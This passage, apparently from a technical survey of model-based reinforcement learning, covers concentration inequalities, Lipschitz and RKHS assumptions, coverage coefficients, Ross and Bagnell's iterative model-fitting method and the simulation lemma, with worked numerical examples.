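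### A Bernstein inequality for pooled data

The sharper bonus uses the variance of the next state's value, whereas Domingues and colleagues use the value's full range, $H$. With finitely many states, the agent can estimate this variance from repeated visits to one state-action pair, because the next states all come from the same distribution. A smoothed estimate instead pools transitions from different state-action pairs, each with its own distribution and weight. Earlier outcomes also influence which pairs the agent visits, so the empirical Bernstein inequality for independent, identically distributed data doesn't apply.

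One property survives the pooling. The value of each observed next state, minus its expected value given its own starting pair, averages zero given the past. Long and colleagues therefore prove an inequality for any martingale differences $X_1,\dots,X_n$ of absolute value at most $c$. With probability at least $1-2(\lfloor\log_2n\rfloor+3)\delta$,

$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^nX_i\Big|\;\le\;2\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^nX_i^2\,\log\frac2\delta}+7\max\{c,1\}\log\frac2\delta.$$

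The inequality holds for $\delta$ below $1/e$. Their other martingale inequality uses conditional variances, which an agent cannot observe. This one replaces them with the squares under the root, which are observed. An earlier version by Peel and co-authors also used observed quantities, but it required successive pairs of observations to be independent given the past.

For 2,000 differences of at most 1 with a typical size of 0.1, the inequality bounds their average by 0.036 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.061 from Azuma–Hoeffding. For 100,000 differences, the bounds are 0.0022 and 0.0086 respectively. To turn the inequality into a bonus, Long and colleagues replace the unknown expected values in $X_i$ with the smoothed estimate. Because the kernel is smooth, the extra error from this replacement is at most proportional to the bandwidth.

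A bonus based on the variance is tighter over long horizons. The variances of the next-state values along an episode add up to the variance of the return, which is at most of order $H^2$, so they cannot be large at every step. A bonus based on the full range allows for $H^2$ at each of the $H$ steps, or $H^3$ in total.

### Lipschitz constants above 1

If $\lambda_p=1.1$, two states that start close together can move 10% further apart at each step. Over 100 steps, their distance can grow by a factor of $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$. Summing these factors over the steps gives a Lipschitz constant of about $138{,}000\,\lambda_r$ for the optimal values. For $\lambda_r=1$, this constant gives no useful bound for states more than about 0.0007 apart, because values cannot differ by more than 100 anyway.

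Long and colleagues assume $\lambda_p<1$, which keeps $L_1$ below $\lambda_r/(1-\lambda_p)$ for every horizon. At $\lambda_p=0.9$ this limit is $10\lambda_r$. Domingues and colleagues allow larger constants, but $L_1$ can then grow exponentially with $H$, and their factor of $H^3$ does not include $L_1$.

This growth is not a weakness of the proofs. Maran and colleagues construct a Lipschitz environment in which only the first two actions matter. Together they determine a very small number, which each later step multiplies by $\lambda_p$, and the final reward is the result. The agent must find the best pair of actions for a reward that, by the last step, varies extremely fast with both. They show that for $\lambda_p>1$ the regret of any algorithm is at least of order

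$$\lambda_p^{\,d(H-2)/(d+2)}\,N^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$$

in the worst case. For $\lambda_p=1.1$, $H=100$ and $d=2$, the first factor is 107; for $d=10$ it is about 2,400.

Requiring $\lambda_p<1$ is a strong restriction, because two copies of the system that start in different states and take the same actions must then get closer together on average. A robot whose action simply shifts its position has $\lambda_p=1$, since both copies move by the same amount. The same is true of the environment in which Long and colleagues test their method, a square where each action moves the agent by 0.1 plus Gaussian noise. Having $\lambda_p=1$ does little harm, because $L_1$ is then $H\lambda_r$. Their method learned fastest and reached the highest return of the six methods they compared in this environment, so it can work outside the theorem's assumptions.

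### Collisions and other discontinuities

Contact with an obstacle may or may not break the Lipschitz condition, depending on the geometry. If a cart stops at a wall at position $w$, its next position is $\min(s+0.1,\,w)$, which is Lipschitz with constant 1. If the cart bounces instead, its position is still continuous but its velocity is not. Two carts that start almost together can end the time step moving in opposite directions, because one hits the wall just before the step ends and the other just after.

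Edges cause jumps in position too. Suppose a ball moves forward by 0.1 if it clears the end of a wall and stops otherwise. Two balls that start 0.001 apart on either side of this edge finish at least 0.1 apart. The distance between them grows at least 100-fold, and this ratio has no limit as the starting points get closer. On a grid, the Lipschitz constant is finite because states cannot be arbitrarily close. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a grid with obstacles, where the constant is 2 because a move can be blocked from one cell but not from its neighbour, which doubles the distance. Over 20 steps, however, a constant of 2 allows the distance to grow by a factor of about a million, far beyond the width of the grid.

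Noise can restore Lipschitz continuity. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 shifts the ball sideways before it reaches the edge, the ball's chance of getting past changes by at most 40 percentage points per 0.01 of starting position. The next-state distribution then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 5, which is finite but far above 1.

A jump raises the average error in the generalisation theorem much less than these constants suggest. A smoothed estimate is badly wrong only in cells that the edge crosses, where it mixes transitions from both sides. With cells of side $b$, a flat edge across a unit cube crosses a fraction of about $b$ of the cells. A jump of size $J$ then adds about $Jb$ to the average bias, which was already of order $Lb$, so the rate $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ is unchanged for evenly spread data. The worst error stays of order $J$, and a policy that stays close to the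 edge would encounter it often.

Rewards can also be discontinuous. In the test environment of Long and colleagues, the reward is 100 inside a target square, $-10$ in two puddles and 0 elsewhere, so no finite $\lambda_r$ exists. When they removed the exploration bonus, the return stayed near zero throughout training. They suggest that the puddles between the start and the target kept the agent away.

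A designer who knows that the environment contains a wall can instead use a class of models with walls at different positions, to avoid smoothing over the edge. This class is misspecified if the real obstacle is, say, a ramp.

### Parametric models and RKHS assumptions

Parametric models avoid exponential dependence on the dimension by fixing the form of the dynamics. In the linear-quadratic regulator, for example, the next state is $As+Ba$ plus Gaussian noise and the reward is quadratic. In the linear Markov decision process (MDP), $P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\mu(s'),\varphi(s,a)\rangle$ for known features $\varphi$ and an unknown $\mu$. In both, the regret grows like $\sqrt N$ and only polynomially in the number of dimensions or features. The features need not be smooth. A tabular MDP is the special case with one feature per state-action pair.

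Assuming that the model lies in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) allows more transition kernels than a fixed formula but fewer than a general Lipschitz condition. An RKHS is built from a known similarity function $k(x,x')$ and contains weighted sums of the functions $k(x_i,\cdot)$ and their limits. Functions that vary more irregularly have larger norms in this space. The usual assumption is that the reward function, and the transition density at each fixed next state, belong to the space and have norms below a known limit.

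In the common Matérn family of similarity functions, a parameter $m$ sets the smoothness. Maran and colleagues cite a regret bound by Vakili and Olkhovskaya of order $N^{(m+d)/(2m+d)}$, which approaches $\sqrt N$ as $m$ grows. For $m=2.5$ and ten dimensions, halving the average shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with at least 4,096 times as many in the worst Lipschitz environment. But the assumption rules out deterministic motion, and small noise makes the norm very large. One can instead assume that the function giving the mean next state lies in an RKHS, and add Gaussian noise separately. Long and colleagues mention work of this kind by Kakade and co-authors on nonlinear control.

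Maran and colleagues drop the similarity function and assume only that the density and the reward have enough derivatives in the state and action. They approximate both by polynomials. If the derivatives up to order $\nu$ are Lipschitz, polynomials of degree $q$ leave an error of order $q^{-(\nu+1)}$ but need up to about $q^d$ coefficients, which is again a trade-off between bias and noise. The regret of their faster algorithm is of order

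$$H^{3/2}\,N^{\frac{2d+\nu+1}{d+2(\nu+1)}},$$

with no exponential growth in $H$. The exponent of $N$ is below 1 only if $\nu+1$ exceeds $d$, so in ten dimensions the bound is uninformative unless $\nu$ is at least 10.

Maran, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Local Linearity*, look for a condition that permits non-smooth noise without exponential growth in $H$. They divide the state-action space into regions and model the values in each region as a separate linear function of known features. The condition is that one step of planning, applied to any such piecewise linear function, gives a result within $\mathcal I$ of another piecewise linear function of this kind. They show that this framework includes all the continuous problems for which earlier work had found regret sublinear in $N$ and polynomial in $H$. However, the agent must know the features and the regions, and the approximation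 error makes regret grow at least like $\mathcal I N$, however many episodes the agent runs.

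## From the states visited in training to those of a new policy

The bounds so far limit a model's error under the distribution that produced its data. The planner then uses the model to choose a policy, and under that policy the agent may visit different states.

Suppose an episode consists of one choice between a road and a bridge. The road leads to a village and a reward of 0.8. The bridge has collapsed, so choosing it leads to the river and a reward of 0. An agent collects data with a policy that takes the road 99.9% of the time. Its model is exactly right about the road but predicts that the bridge leads to a treasure worth 1. The model's total variation from the truth is 0 on the road and 1 on the bridge, so its average error under the data is only 0.001. The planner chooses the bridge every time because its predicted reward is higher. The real return is then 0, and the model's error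 under the new policy is 1.

Testing the model on more data of the same kind would probably not reveal the error. After 2,000 episodes, there is a 14% chance that the agent has never tried the bridge, in which case the model fits every observed transition. Even the bound for a class of 1,000 models allows a gap of 0.05, fifty times the error that ruins the plan.

An error in the other direction does less harm. If the bridge were sound and worth 1, and the model predicted 0, the agent would stay on the road and lose 0.2. Planners favour policies that the model overrates, even when the model has no bias. If 100 policies all have a true return of 0.5, and the predictions have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 0.05, the highest prediction is 0.63 on average.

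*RENEW* (2026) calls this problem model exploitation and describes it as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the phrase became standard only after 2018, but economists have known a related problem since 1976 as the Lucas critique, in which a policy rule derived from an estimated model can fail once people adapt to it. Model-free agents have some protection because they act on their mistakes and see the results, while a planner working inside a model gets no such correction where data are scarce.

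### The coverage coefficient

Let $d$ be the distribution of the data and $\pi$ a new policy. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between their visitation probabilities,

$$c_d^\pi=\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d(s,a)},$$

taken over the pairs that $\pi$ visits. It is never below 1, because both distributions sum to 1. For any error $g(s,a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[g]=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d(s,a)}\,g(s,a)\;\le\;c_d^\pi\;\mathbb E_d[g].$$

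At the fork, the policy of always taking the bridge has a coefficient of 1/0.001 = 1,000. The inequality therefore gives a bound of $1{,}000\times0.001=1$, which equals the model's error under that policy.

The usefulness of the bound depends on the choice of $g$. If noise gives even the true model a raw loss of 0.1, a coefficient of 10 produces a useless bound of 1. The squared total variation in the maximum-likelihood theorem works much better because it is zero for the true model. For 1,000 models, 20 steps and 2,000 episodes, the theorem bounds the average squared total variation by 0.0129. A coefficient of 10 raises this bound to 0.129, so the average total variation under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{0.129}=0.36$. Applying the coefficient directly to the bound on the average total variation, 0.114, would give 1.14.

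The coefficient is infinite if the new policy visits a state-action pair that the data distribution never produces, as it did in the three-state example by waiting in state 2. If the agent replaces a tenth of its episodes with random actions, waiting in state 2 gets probability 1/96 and the coefficient falls to 40. The inequality is still loose because it applies the worst ratio to every pair. For the faulty model in that example, it bounds the excess risk by 2.0, but the actual value is 0.42.

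With continuous actions the coefficient can be infinite even if the data policy could have taken every action. Suppose it draws a steering angle from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new policy shifts the mean to 1. The ratio of the densities at angle $x$ is $e^{x-1/2}$, which has no upper limit. But the large ratios occur at angles that are rare under both policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an error between 0 and 1 satisfies

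$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[g]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_d\big[(d^\pi/d)^2\big]\;\mathbb E_d[g]},$$

and the mean squared ratio here is $e\approx2.7$. An average error of 0.001 under the data therefore becomes at most 0.052.

The coefficient can be much larger when the horizon is long. If only one of two actions keeps the agent on a narrow path at each of 20 steps, an agent that acts at random reaches the end of the path about once in a million episodes. The policy that follows the path then has a coefficient of about a million.

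### The batch theorem

Ross and Bagnell first analyse an agent that collects its data once. It draws independent state-action pairs from an exploration distribution $\nu$, fits a model $\hat M$, and plans a policy $\hat\pi$ with a known cost function. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's real expected cost, $\hat J(\pi)$ the cost that the model predicts, and $\pi'$ any policy to compare with. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi')=\big[J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\pi')\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi')-J(\pi')\big].$$

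The middle bracket is the planner's own shortfall inside the model, $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$, which is at most zero if the planner finds the model's best policy. The outer brackets are prediction errors, one for each policy, and each depends on the model's error along that policy's own trajectories. Changing the distribution to $\nu$ in both gives the batch theorem. Written with total variation, it is

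$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi')+\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+\big(c_\nu^{\hat\pi}+c_\nu^{\pi'}\big)\,G\,\epsilon_\nu,$$

where $\epsilon_\nu$ is the model's average total variation error under $\nu$ and $G$ converts one-step error into total cost, a matter of the horizon. At the fork, with cost equal to 1 minus reward, $G$ is 1. The bridge has a coefficient of 1,000 and the road one of 1.001, so the theorem allows a loss of 1.001. The real loss is 0.8. Ross and Bagnell also construct cases in which the two sides are equal, so no better proof can improve the theorem in general.

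No method can avoid the coefficient of $\pi'$, because an agent can't be expected to match a policy that spends its time where there is almost no data. The coefficient of $\hat\pi$ arises only because the data is collected once, before $\hat\pi$ is known, so a guarantee has to allow for the worst policy the planner might return. The safest $\nu$ is then often uniform. With 100 states and 4 actions, a uniform $\nu$ limits both coefficients to 400, but this limit grows with the size of the environment. Uniform sampling also usually requires a simulator that can start from any state.

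### Adding data from each new policy

Their remedy extends DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, a method from imitation learning. The agent plans a policy $\pi_i$ with its current model $M_i$, then collects transitions from the mixture

$$\rho_i=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac12d^{\pi_i}.$$

The method adds the new data to everything collected so far, refits the model and plans again. At the fork, an optimistic model leads the agent to the bridge once. About half of the next batch then ends in the river, and if the refitted model can represent the bridge's collapse, the new plan avoids the bridge.

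Write $e_i(s,a)$ for the total variation error of $M_i$. The two prediction errors at iteration $i$ depend on the averages of $e_i$ under $\pi_i$ and $\pi'$, and these satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_i}}[e_i]+\mathbb E_{d^{\pi'}}[e_i]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_i}}[e_i]+c_\nu^{\pi'}\,\mathbb E_\nu[e_i]\;\le\;2\,c_\nu^{\pi'}\,\mathbb E_{\rho_i}[e_i].$$

The coefficient of $\pi_i$ has gone, because the agent samples from $\pi_i$ directly. What remains is the error of each model on data that arrive after the agent has chosen it, which is what online learning controls. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that the average loss of its successive models exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight by an amount $\epsilon_{\text{reg}}$ that tends to zero. For many model classes the log loss is convex in the parameters, and refitting to all past data with a regulariser is then such an algorithm. The best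 policy in the sequence therefore satisfies

$$\min_iJ(\pi_i)\;\le\;J(\pi')+\bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+2\,c_\nu^{\pi'}\,G\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{mdl}}+\epsilon_{\text{reg}}\big),$$

where $\bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the average planning shortfall and $\epsilon_{\text{mdl}}$ is the error of the best model in the class under the average of the $\rho_i$. With finitely many samples per iteration, a martingale inequality adds a further term that shrinks as the data grow.

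If the best model in a misspecified class has a KL divergence of 0.02 from the truth, Pinsker's inequality limits its total variation error to 0.1. With a coefficient of 5 for the comparison policy, the guaranteed bound on the loss then never falls below $G$. No one can compute $\epsilon_{\text{mdl}}$ beforehand, because it depends on the policies that the agent will try. Ross and Bagnell therefore conclude that either the method finds a good policy or no model in the class fits the combined data, in which case the designer knows to change the class. The batch method has no such guarantee, because it can fit its data well and still produce a poor policy.

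The theorem covers the best policy in the sequence, or one chosen at random, but not necessarily the last. Extending it to the last policy requires the visitation distributions to converge, which is not guaranteed. Half of the data must also keep coming from exploration throughout training. If the agent explores only at the start, those transitions become a tiny share of the data, and a model that cannot fit everything may be less accurate on the states that a better policy would visit.

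### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. They compared it with the batch method under three exploration distributions: small random deviations from the desired trajectory, the flights of an expert controller, and the same flights with noise in the controls. They also ran an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which uses the expert's flights only in its first iteration. They averaged all results over 20 runs.

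In the hovering task, every method fitted a linear model to 100 new transitions per iteration, for 50 iterations without a control delay and 100 with the one-step delay that makes the model class misspecified. Each test flight lasted 400 steps, or 20 seconds. In both versions, the iterative method clearly outperformed the batch method for every exploration distribution. Given enough iterations, it flew well with all three distributions, while the batch method flew well with only one. The iterative method also eventually beat the expert, whose controller used a linear approximation around the hover position that was less accurate in the states the noise pushed the helicopter into. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the missing exploration data.

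The other task was a "nose-in funnel", four full circles with the nose pointing at the centre. The methods fitted a separate linear correction for each time step and collected 500 transitions per iteration. The iterative method again beat the batch method with every exploration distribution. The experiments cover two manoeuvres in one simulator with a known cost function, but the delayed hover is a fair test of the theory for misspecified model classes.

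### Policy drift

An agent can avoid collecting new data by keeping its policy close to the ones that produced the old data. Two policies that differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation in every state can be coupled so that they follow the same trajectory until they first choose different actions, which happens with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Their state-action distributions at step $h$ therefore differ by at most $h\epsilon$ in total variation, and the expected value of a loss between 0 and 1 rises by at most $h\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.01$, the average rise over 20 steps is at most 0.105. This bound does not require a finite coverage coefficient.

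Qian and colleagues take this route from the average distribution of the training policies to the distribution of a final policy $\hat\pi$. They assume that the state distribution $\mathcal D_h^\pi$ is Lipschitz in the policy, in the sense that

$$\sup_{f}\Big|\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_h^{\pi}}[f]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_h^{\pi'}}[f]\Big|\;\le\;L\,\max_s\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

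where $f$ ranges over their class of optimal action values. By the argument above, this always holds with $L=(h-1)H$, so the real content of the assumption is that $L$ is smaller. They also assume that training starts from the uniform policy and that each update changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most $\alpha$. Their Lemma 4 sets $\alpha=4\log|\mathcal A|/N^2$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and bounds the drift by

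$$L\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal A|}.$$

The proof goes from $\hat\pi$ back to the uniform policy, then forward through the updates. The first step contributes at most $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal A|/2}$ to the bound, by Pinsker's inequality, and the second contributes at most the same amount on average.

This term does not shrink with $N$, and it remains in their bound for infinitely many episodes. The limit on the updates does not tighten the bound on the drift. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the Lipschitz condition alone bounds the drift by $L$, whereas the lemma gives $1.18L$ for two actions and $1.67L$ for four.

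A useful version would measure the distance from the last training policy instead of the first. If $\hat\pi$ is the last policy, its average distance to the earlier ones is at most $N\sqrt{\alpha/8}$. To reduce this bound to 0.1 with 2,000 episodes, $\alpha$ must be $2\times10^{-8}$. No action's probability can then change by more than 0.2 during training, which is a small change for an agent that is learning.

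The agent can also discard old episodes, which reduces drift but widens the statistical gap. Suppose each update moves the visitation distribution by at most 0.0001 in total variation. With 1,000 models and 20 steps, using all 2,000 episodes gives a drift of up to 0.10 and a statistical gap of 0.057, for a total of up to 0.157. Using only the last 860 episodes gives a drift of up to 0.043 and a gap of 0.087, for a total of up to 0.130. If each update moved the distribution less, it would be worth keeping more episodes.

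### How fast model error grows in practice

Worst-case drift bounds assume that the model is completely wrong wherever the new policy departs from the old one. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) found that this assumption in effect added $2\epsilon_\pi$ to the model's error for a policy change of size $\epsilon_\pi$. The resulting bound was best when the agent never used the model, which made their analysis useless as a guide.

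They therefore measured the growth. They trained a model on the states of one data-collecting policy, continued to improve the policy without retraining the model, and recorded the model's loss under each intermediate policy. The loss rose with the KL divergence from the original policy. With more training data it started lower and also rose more slowly, so extra data from the old policy improved predictions for nearby new ones. Replacing the factor of 2 with the measured slope gave

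$$\epsilon_{m'}\approx\epsilon_m+\epsilon_\pi\,\frac{d\epsilon_{m'}}{d\epsilon_\pi},$$

where $\epsilon_m$ and $\epsilon_{m'}$ are the errors under the old and new policies. With this estimate and a sufficiently accurate model, the analysis does recommend short simulated runs. But the slope is an average over the states that a few policies happened to visit. At the fork, it would look harmless until the planner found the bridge.

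Their algorithm starts its simulated runs from recorded states and keeps them short. On a simulated one-legged hopper, returns under the model were highly correlated with returns in the real environment, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the return. Short runs seem to give a policy little opportunity to exploit the model. Runs of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

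Later work turned to agents that cannot collect more data. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes three such methods from 2020 and 2021: MOReL steers policies away from uncertain regions, MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, and COMBO builds similar caution into its policy optimisation. Pessimism can remove the coefficient of $\hat\pi$ without any new data. If the penalties are large enough to cover the model's errors, the penalised prediction for a policy never exceeds its real return. The chosen policy's real return is then at least as high as its penalised prediction, which is at least as high as the one for $\pi'$, so the guarantee depends only on the penalties along the path of $\pi'$. At the fork, a large penalty on the rarely tried bridge makes the agent take the road. However, it is hard to know how large the errors are where there are hardly any data.

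Current planners still overestimate their returns. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the discounted returns that planners predicted with those they received on a simulated navigation task. Every planner overestimated its return, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. The paper attributes this to a value function that is deliberately trained to favour high outcomes. Combining gradient-based planning with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone, although the purely gradient-based planner was slightly more optimistic than the others at 20 and 30 steps.

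### Bounds for every policy at once

If the data cover every state-action pair, the model can be accurate everywhere and it no longer matters which policy the planner picks. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* proves a bound of this type for tabular models. Each of $n$ agents follows an expert with probability $1-\sigma$ and otherwise acts at random, so every joint action has probability at least $\sigma^n/|\mathcal A|$ in every state, where $|\mathcal A|$ now counts joint actions. Let $d_{\min}$ be the long-run probability of the least-visited state. No policy's coverage coefficient can then exceed $|\mathcal A|/(d_{\min}\sigma^n)$. With enough transitions $m$, and apart from a term for the network's own fitting error, the total variation error at every state and action is at most

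$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,\log\!\big(2^{S+1}S|\mathcal A|/\delta\big)}{m\,d_{\min}\,\sigma^n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The bound requires 63 million transitions for an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence with 100 states, 4 actions, one agent, $\sigma=0.5$ and $d_{\min}=0.001$. At $\sigma=0.1$, each additional agent multiplies the requirement by ten, before counting its extra actions. A single state that is ten times rarer also multiplies it by ten, even if no sensible policy would go there. The proof assumes that the process mixes and keeps returning to every state, so the bound does not apply to the locked rooms.

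More randomness does not always improve coverage, because $d_{\min}$ depends on $\sigma$. In one test task, agents in a narrow corridor must use a small recess to pass each other. Nearly random agents ($\sigma=0.99$) rarely manage this, and their data covered only 13% of the states in which coordination matters. The bound therefore gets worse again at high $\sigma$.

The same holds for noughts and crosses, where coverage can be calculated exactly. Without randomness, expert play never produces more than 10 of the 5,478 reachable boards. Fully random play is the fastest way to cover 90% of all boards, taking about 2,955 episodes. But the fastest way to cover 90% of the single deviations from expert play and the replies to them is to play about 28% of moves at random, which takes only 112 episodes. An agent therefore needs much less exploration if its new policy will stay near the expert's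 than if it might reach any state.

The training data must also cover the new policy's actions in each state, because the coverage coefficient compares state-action pairs. The same paper tested this by comparing models trained on identical boards, some with varied moves and others with only the expert's move on each board. Those trained on varied moves predicted unseen moves better in every comparison.

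## How error grows with the horizon and shrinks with more trajectories

A planner chooses between policies by their predicted returns, so a bound on one-step error is useful only if it also limits the error in those returns. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration, bounds the error in predicted returns in terms of one-step error. It is the source of the factor $G$ in Ross and Bagnell's theorems and the reason planning guarantees depend on the horizon.

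### The simulation lemma

Let $J(\pi)$ now be a policy's real expected return and $\hat J(\pi)$ the return the model predicts. The model has kernel $Q$ and reward function $\hat r$. Let $V_h(s)$ be the expected sum of rewards from step $h$ to the end under $\pi$ in the real environment, and $\hat V_h(s)$ the same sum in the model. Both are zero after step $H$. All rewards, real and predicted, lie between 0 and 1.

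Each value is a reward plus the expected value one step later. Subtracting the two equations, and adding and subtracting the expected value of $\hat V_{h+1}$ under the real kernel, gives

$$V_h(s)-\hat V_h(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\xi_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(V_{h+1}(s')-\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big)\Big],$$

$$\xi_h(s,a)=r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-Q(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V_{h+1}(s').$$

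The last part of the first equation is the same gap one step later, averaged over real next states. Substituting the equation into itself from step 1 onwards leaves only the one-step errors, each averaged over the states that $\pi$ really reaches:

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_h^\pi}\big[\xi_h(s,a)\big].$$

This is the identity that Zhu and colleagues use. Only $H-h$ rewards remain after step $h$, so $\hat V_{h+1}$ lies between 0 and $H-h$, and replacing $P$ by $Q$ changes its expected value by at most $H-h$ times the total variation distance. Hence

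$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{d_h^\pi}\Big[|r-\hat r|+(H-h)\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\Big].$$

One could instead add and subtract the expected value of $V_{h+1}$ under $Q$, and the same steps would then give an average over the states that the policy visits inside the model. That version is equally valid but harder to use, because the agent has no data on states that only the model generates. The version above takes every expectation under the real visitation distribution of the policy being evaluated, where the generalisation theorem bounds the model's risk, with a coverage assumption if necessary.

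The rewards that a model assigns to impossible states, such as the garbled images in Talvitie's shooting game, still affect $\hat V_{h+1}$. The lemma allows for this by letting $\hat V_{h+1}$ take any value up to $H-h$. It therefore requires predicted rewards between 0 and 1, which excludes the wrong model in Jiang's second counterexample because it predicts a reward of 100.

In the three-state example, suppose state 3 gives a reward of 1 and the other states give 0. The policy that always advances has a real return of 1/4, but the faulty model, in which advancing from state 2 always succeeds, predicts 1/2, an error of 1/4. The lemma's bound is also 1/4, because at step 2 the agent is in state 2 with probability 1/2, the total variation error there is 1/2, and one step remains. For the policy that advances from state 1 and waits in state 2, the bound is 1/2 but the actual error is 0. The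 model sends the waiting agent to state 1 instead of leaving it in state 2, and both states have value 0 with one step to go.

If the total variation error is at most $\epsilon$ at every step and the reward error is at most $\epsilon_r$, the sum is at most $H\epsilon_r+\tfrac{H(H-1)}2\epsilon$. If we know only that the total variation error averages $\epsilon$ over the steps, the coefficient of $\epsilon$ doubles to $H(H-1)$, because all of the error might occur at step 1. With 20 steps and $\epsilon=0.01$, the $\epsilon$ term is 1.9 in the first case and 3.8 in the second.

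### Quadratic growth and the tightest form of the lemma

Reward errors add up, but a wrong transition can cost the agent every later reward, so the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the horizon. Zhu and colleagues give a chain that shows this growth is real. In the true environment the agent moves along the chain and collects a reward of 1 at every step after the first. In the model, each transition has probability $\epsilon$ of dropping the agent into a state that it can never leave and that gives no reward. The model underestimates the return by

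$$\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big]=\frac{H(H-1)}2\,\epsilon+O(H^3\epsilon^2),$$

which matches the lemma to first order in $\epsilon$.

The two differ for larger errors because the lemma counts some probability twice. After $t$ steps it allows the model to have misplaced $t\epsilon$ of the probability, which eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track instead how much the real and simulated state distributions still overlap. If the error is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, each step preserves at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the overlap. This gives

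$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\;\le\;H-\frac{1-\epsilon_r}{\epsilon}\Big(1-(1-\epsilon)^H\Big).$$

With exact rewards, the right-hand side is the chain's error for every $\epsilon$, so no better bound is possible under these assumptions, even by a constant factor. For a one-step error of 0.01:

| Horizon | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 199 | 113 |
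| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

The improvement matters mainly when the predictions are poor. At 1,000 steps, the old bound is five times the largest possible return, while the new one is 90% of it. Lobel and Parr also show that the old bound is the best linear approximation to theirs for small errors. In the discounted version, a model error of $\epsilon$ acts like lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\epsilon)$.

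Lobel and Parr's bound requires a limit on the error in every state, but the generalisation theorem limits only the average error. Suppose each episode draws a number uniformly from 1 to 20, which the state records, and the model wrongly predicts that rewards stop after that step but is right at all other steps. The average error is 0.05 at every step. If the agent really receives a reward of 1 at each of 20 steps, the model underestimates the return by 9.5 on average, which equals the simulation lemma's bound. Lobel and Parr's formula would give 7.2, which is too low. For average errors, a smaller correction to the lemma is safe, because the misplaced probability after $t$ steps is at most the sum of the earlier errors and never more than 1.

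Jiang calls this growth linear, because the discounted bound is $V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the L1 error and he treats the largest value, $V_{\max}$, as a unit of measurement. Others substitute $V_{\max}=1/(1-\gamma)$ and call the same bound quadratic. Jiang adds that for planning, popular model-free methods often have one more factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. He attributes the bad reputation of learned models for compounding errors to one-step losses that do not control total variation, rather than to the way errors accumulate.

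### Short simulated runs and changes of policy

An agent can reduce the horizon factor by simulating only $k$ steps and then using an estimate of the remaining return. The same telescoping argument bounds the error by $\epsilon\sum_{h=1}^k(H-h)$ plus the average error of the estimate on the real states at step $k+1$. With $H=100$ and a one-step error of $\epsilon=0.01$, five simulated steps contribute at most 4.85, compared with 49.5 for a full episode. The total bound is lower only if the estimate's average error is smaller than the simulation error it replaces.

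In *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Ramadge (2020) similarly prove that when runs branch off from recorded states, the error increases with the expected length of the branch, for both random and deterministic transitions. They also recover the quadratic bound for full-length runs using the model's average error instead of the largest expected error at any step, which Janner and colleagues used.

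Applying an error bound to a new policy adds a term that also grows with the horizon. Suppose the new policy differs from the old one by at most $\eta$ in total variation in every state. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound from the old policy to the new one by adding up to $\tfrac{H(H+1)(H+2)}6\,\eta$, which is 15.4 for 20 steps and $\eta=0.01$. Fan and Ramadge instead compare the two policies' returns in the real environment, then the old policy's real and predicted returns, and then the two policies' returns in the model. The first and last comparisons each add at most $\tfrac{H(H+1)}2\,\eta$, or 4.2 together in the same example, so this method gives a tighter bound when the horizon is long.

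### Smooth dynamics

Total variation is uninformative for systems such as the cart, so for these Zhu and colleagues replace $(H-h)\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ in the lemma with $L_{h+1}W_1(P,Q)$, where $L_{h+1}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model's value function $\hat V_{h+1}$. They still take the averages under the real visitation distribution.

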